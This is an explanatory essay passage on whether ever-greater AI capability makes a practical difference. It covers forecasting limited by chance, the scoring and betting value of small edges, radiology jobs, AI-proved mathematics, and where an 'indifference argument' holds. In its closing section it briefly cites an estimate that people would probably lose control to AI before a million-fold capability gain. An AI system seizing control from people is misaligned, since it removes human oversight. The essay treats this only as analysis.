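Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2025 that AI has little room to outperform people on some important tasks, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. Their two main examples are forecasting geopolitical events and mass persuasion, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay of the same name. They predict that AI won't become meaningfully better than people at either. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring more control over the world.

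Chance could limit how well a forecaster does. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For events that have a 70% chance of happening, someone who always says 60% will average 0.22, and someone who always says 70% will average 0.21. Even unlimited intelligence can't improve on 0.21 with the same information.

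That difference of 0.01 could still be worth a fortune. Suppose a market keeps offering bets at odds that imply 60%, and the better forecaster stakes a quarter of her money each time. After about 320 independent bets, she will typically have a thousand times her starting money, as long as people keep taking the bets. Gwern's argument about small advantages applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that AI's forecasts will never be much better than a good human team's and still underestimate what AI could do with those forecasts.

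Their argument also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. An event may look 70% likely only because nobody has read everything relevant to it, in which case an AI that reads more can forecast it better. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that events have already falsified their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, or soon will, and compares these predictions to the history of chess. Chess is an imperfect comparison because it involves no luck. People were hundreds of rating points below perfect play because they made mistakes, whereas some of a political forecaster's errors are due to chance. A better test would give a series of increasingly capable AIs the same questions as trained human teams. If the AIs' scores stop improving at about the human level, chance is probably the limit. If they keep improving, people were further from the limit than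 Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

Their other argument is that ability takes time to have any effect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a long causal chain between what AI can do and its impact on society, with benefits and risks arising when people deploy it. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but according to the British magazine Prospect, the Mayo Clinic has hired 55% more of them since then and now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists can do anything in particular better than AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, a far more capable AI might not change the number of radiologists much either, at least for a while.

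### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good test of the sceptics' examples because most of Amodei's other limits hardly apply to it. A proof needs no laboratory, patients or permission, and a computer can check it. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, once argued that people would stay ahead of computers in mathematics. He said theorists had shown that some problems would always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who could push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replied that chess and Go are difficult in the same sense and that computers had already overtaken people at both.

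By 2026, AI had also made this argument out of date. Genewein and colleagues list several results from that year. An OpenAI system proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid's motion can become infinitely violent in a finite time if an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also wrote hundreds of mathematical papers in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Another result was a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

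These results show that human mathematicians were not close to the limit of what anyone could prove. They came from AI only somewhat beyond the human level, so they are little help in judging what a billion-fold gain would add. They are also consistent with Amodei's view, since he would expect AI to do best in a subject that needs almost nothing except thought. But they count against arguments that infer AI's limits from the difficulty of a whole class of problems, because a theorem about the hardest cases is a very poor guide to the cases that people care about.

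Mathematics also has no perfect score, because there are always more theorems to prove, and some of them have no short proof. An AI with unlimited computing power could check every possible proof up to any length, while a billion times today's computing power would add only about 30 binary digits to the longest proof an exhaustive search could find. In mathematics, a billion-fold gain therefore always falls short of an unlimited one, though few people outside the subject would notice the difference.

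### How much of the indifference argument survives

The indifference argument holds up well for contests between people and AI. On Greenblatt's figures, people would probably lose control before a million-fold gain, and further gains can't make a hopeless position much worse. The argument also holds for projects that mostly involve waiting and for forecasts limited by chance or chaos. In these cases, people might not be able to tell a billion-fold gain from a much smaller one.

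The argument fails for tasks that have no perfect score or give no credit for coming close, such as mathematics, exact searches and very long tasks that a single mistake would ruin. It also fails for contests between AIs, because two machines that both beat people every time can still differ greatly in skill.

Most of the things people hope AI will do are hard to place on either side of this line. Genewein and colleagues caution that even an AI far beyond the human level wouldn't necessarily be able to cure ageing. If the main obstacle is decades of missing data on how people age, a billion-fold gain would do about as much as an unlimited one. If the obstacle is finding the right drug, whether the ceiling matters depends on how good the drug has to be. Chemists often put the number of possible drug-sized molecules at around 10⁶⁰, so a billion times today's computing power wouldn't come close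 to checking them all. That limit matters if only one molecule is good enough, but if thousands are, a much lower ceiling could be sufficient.
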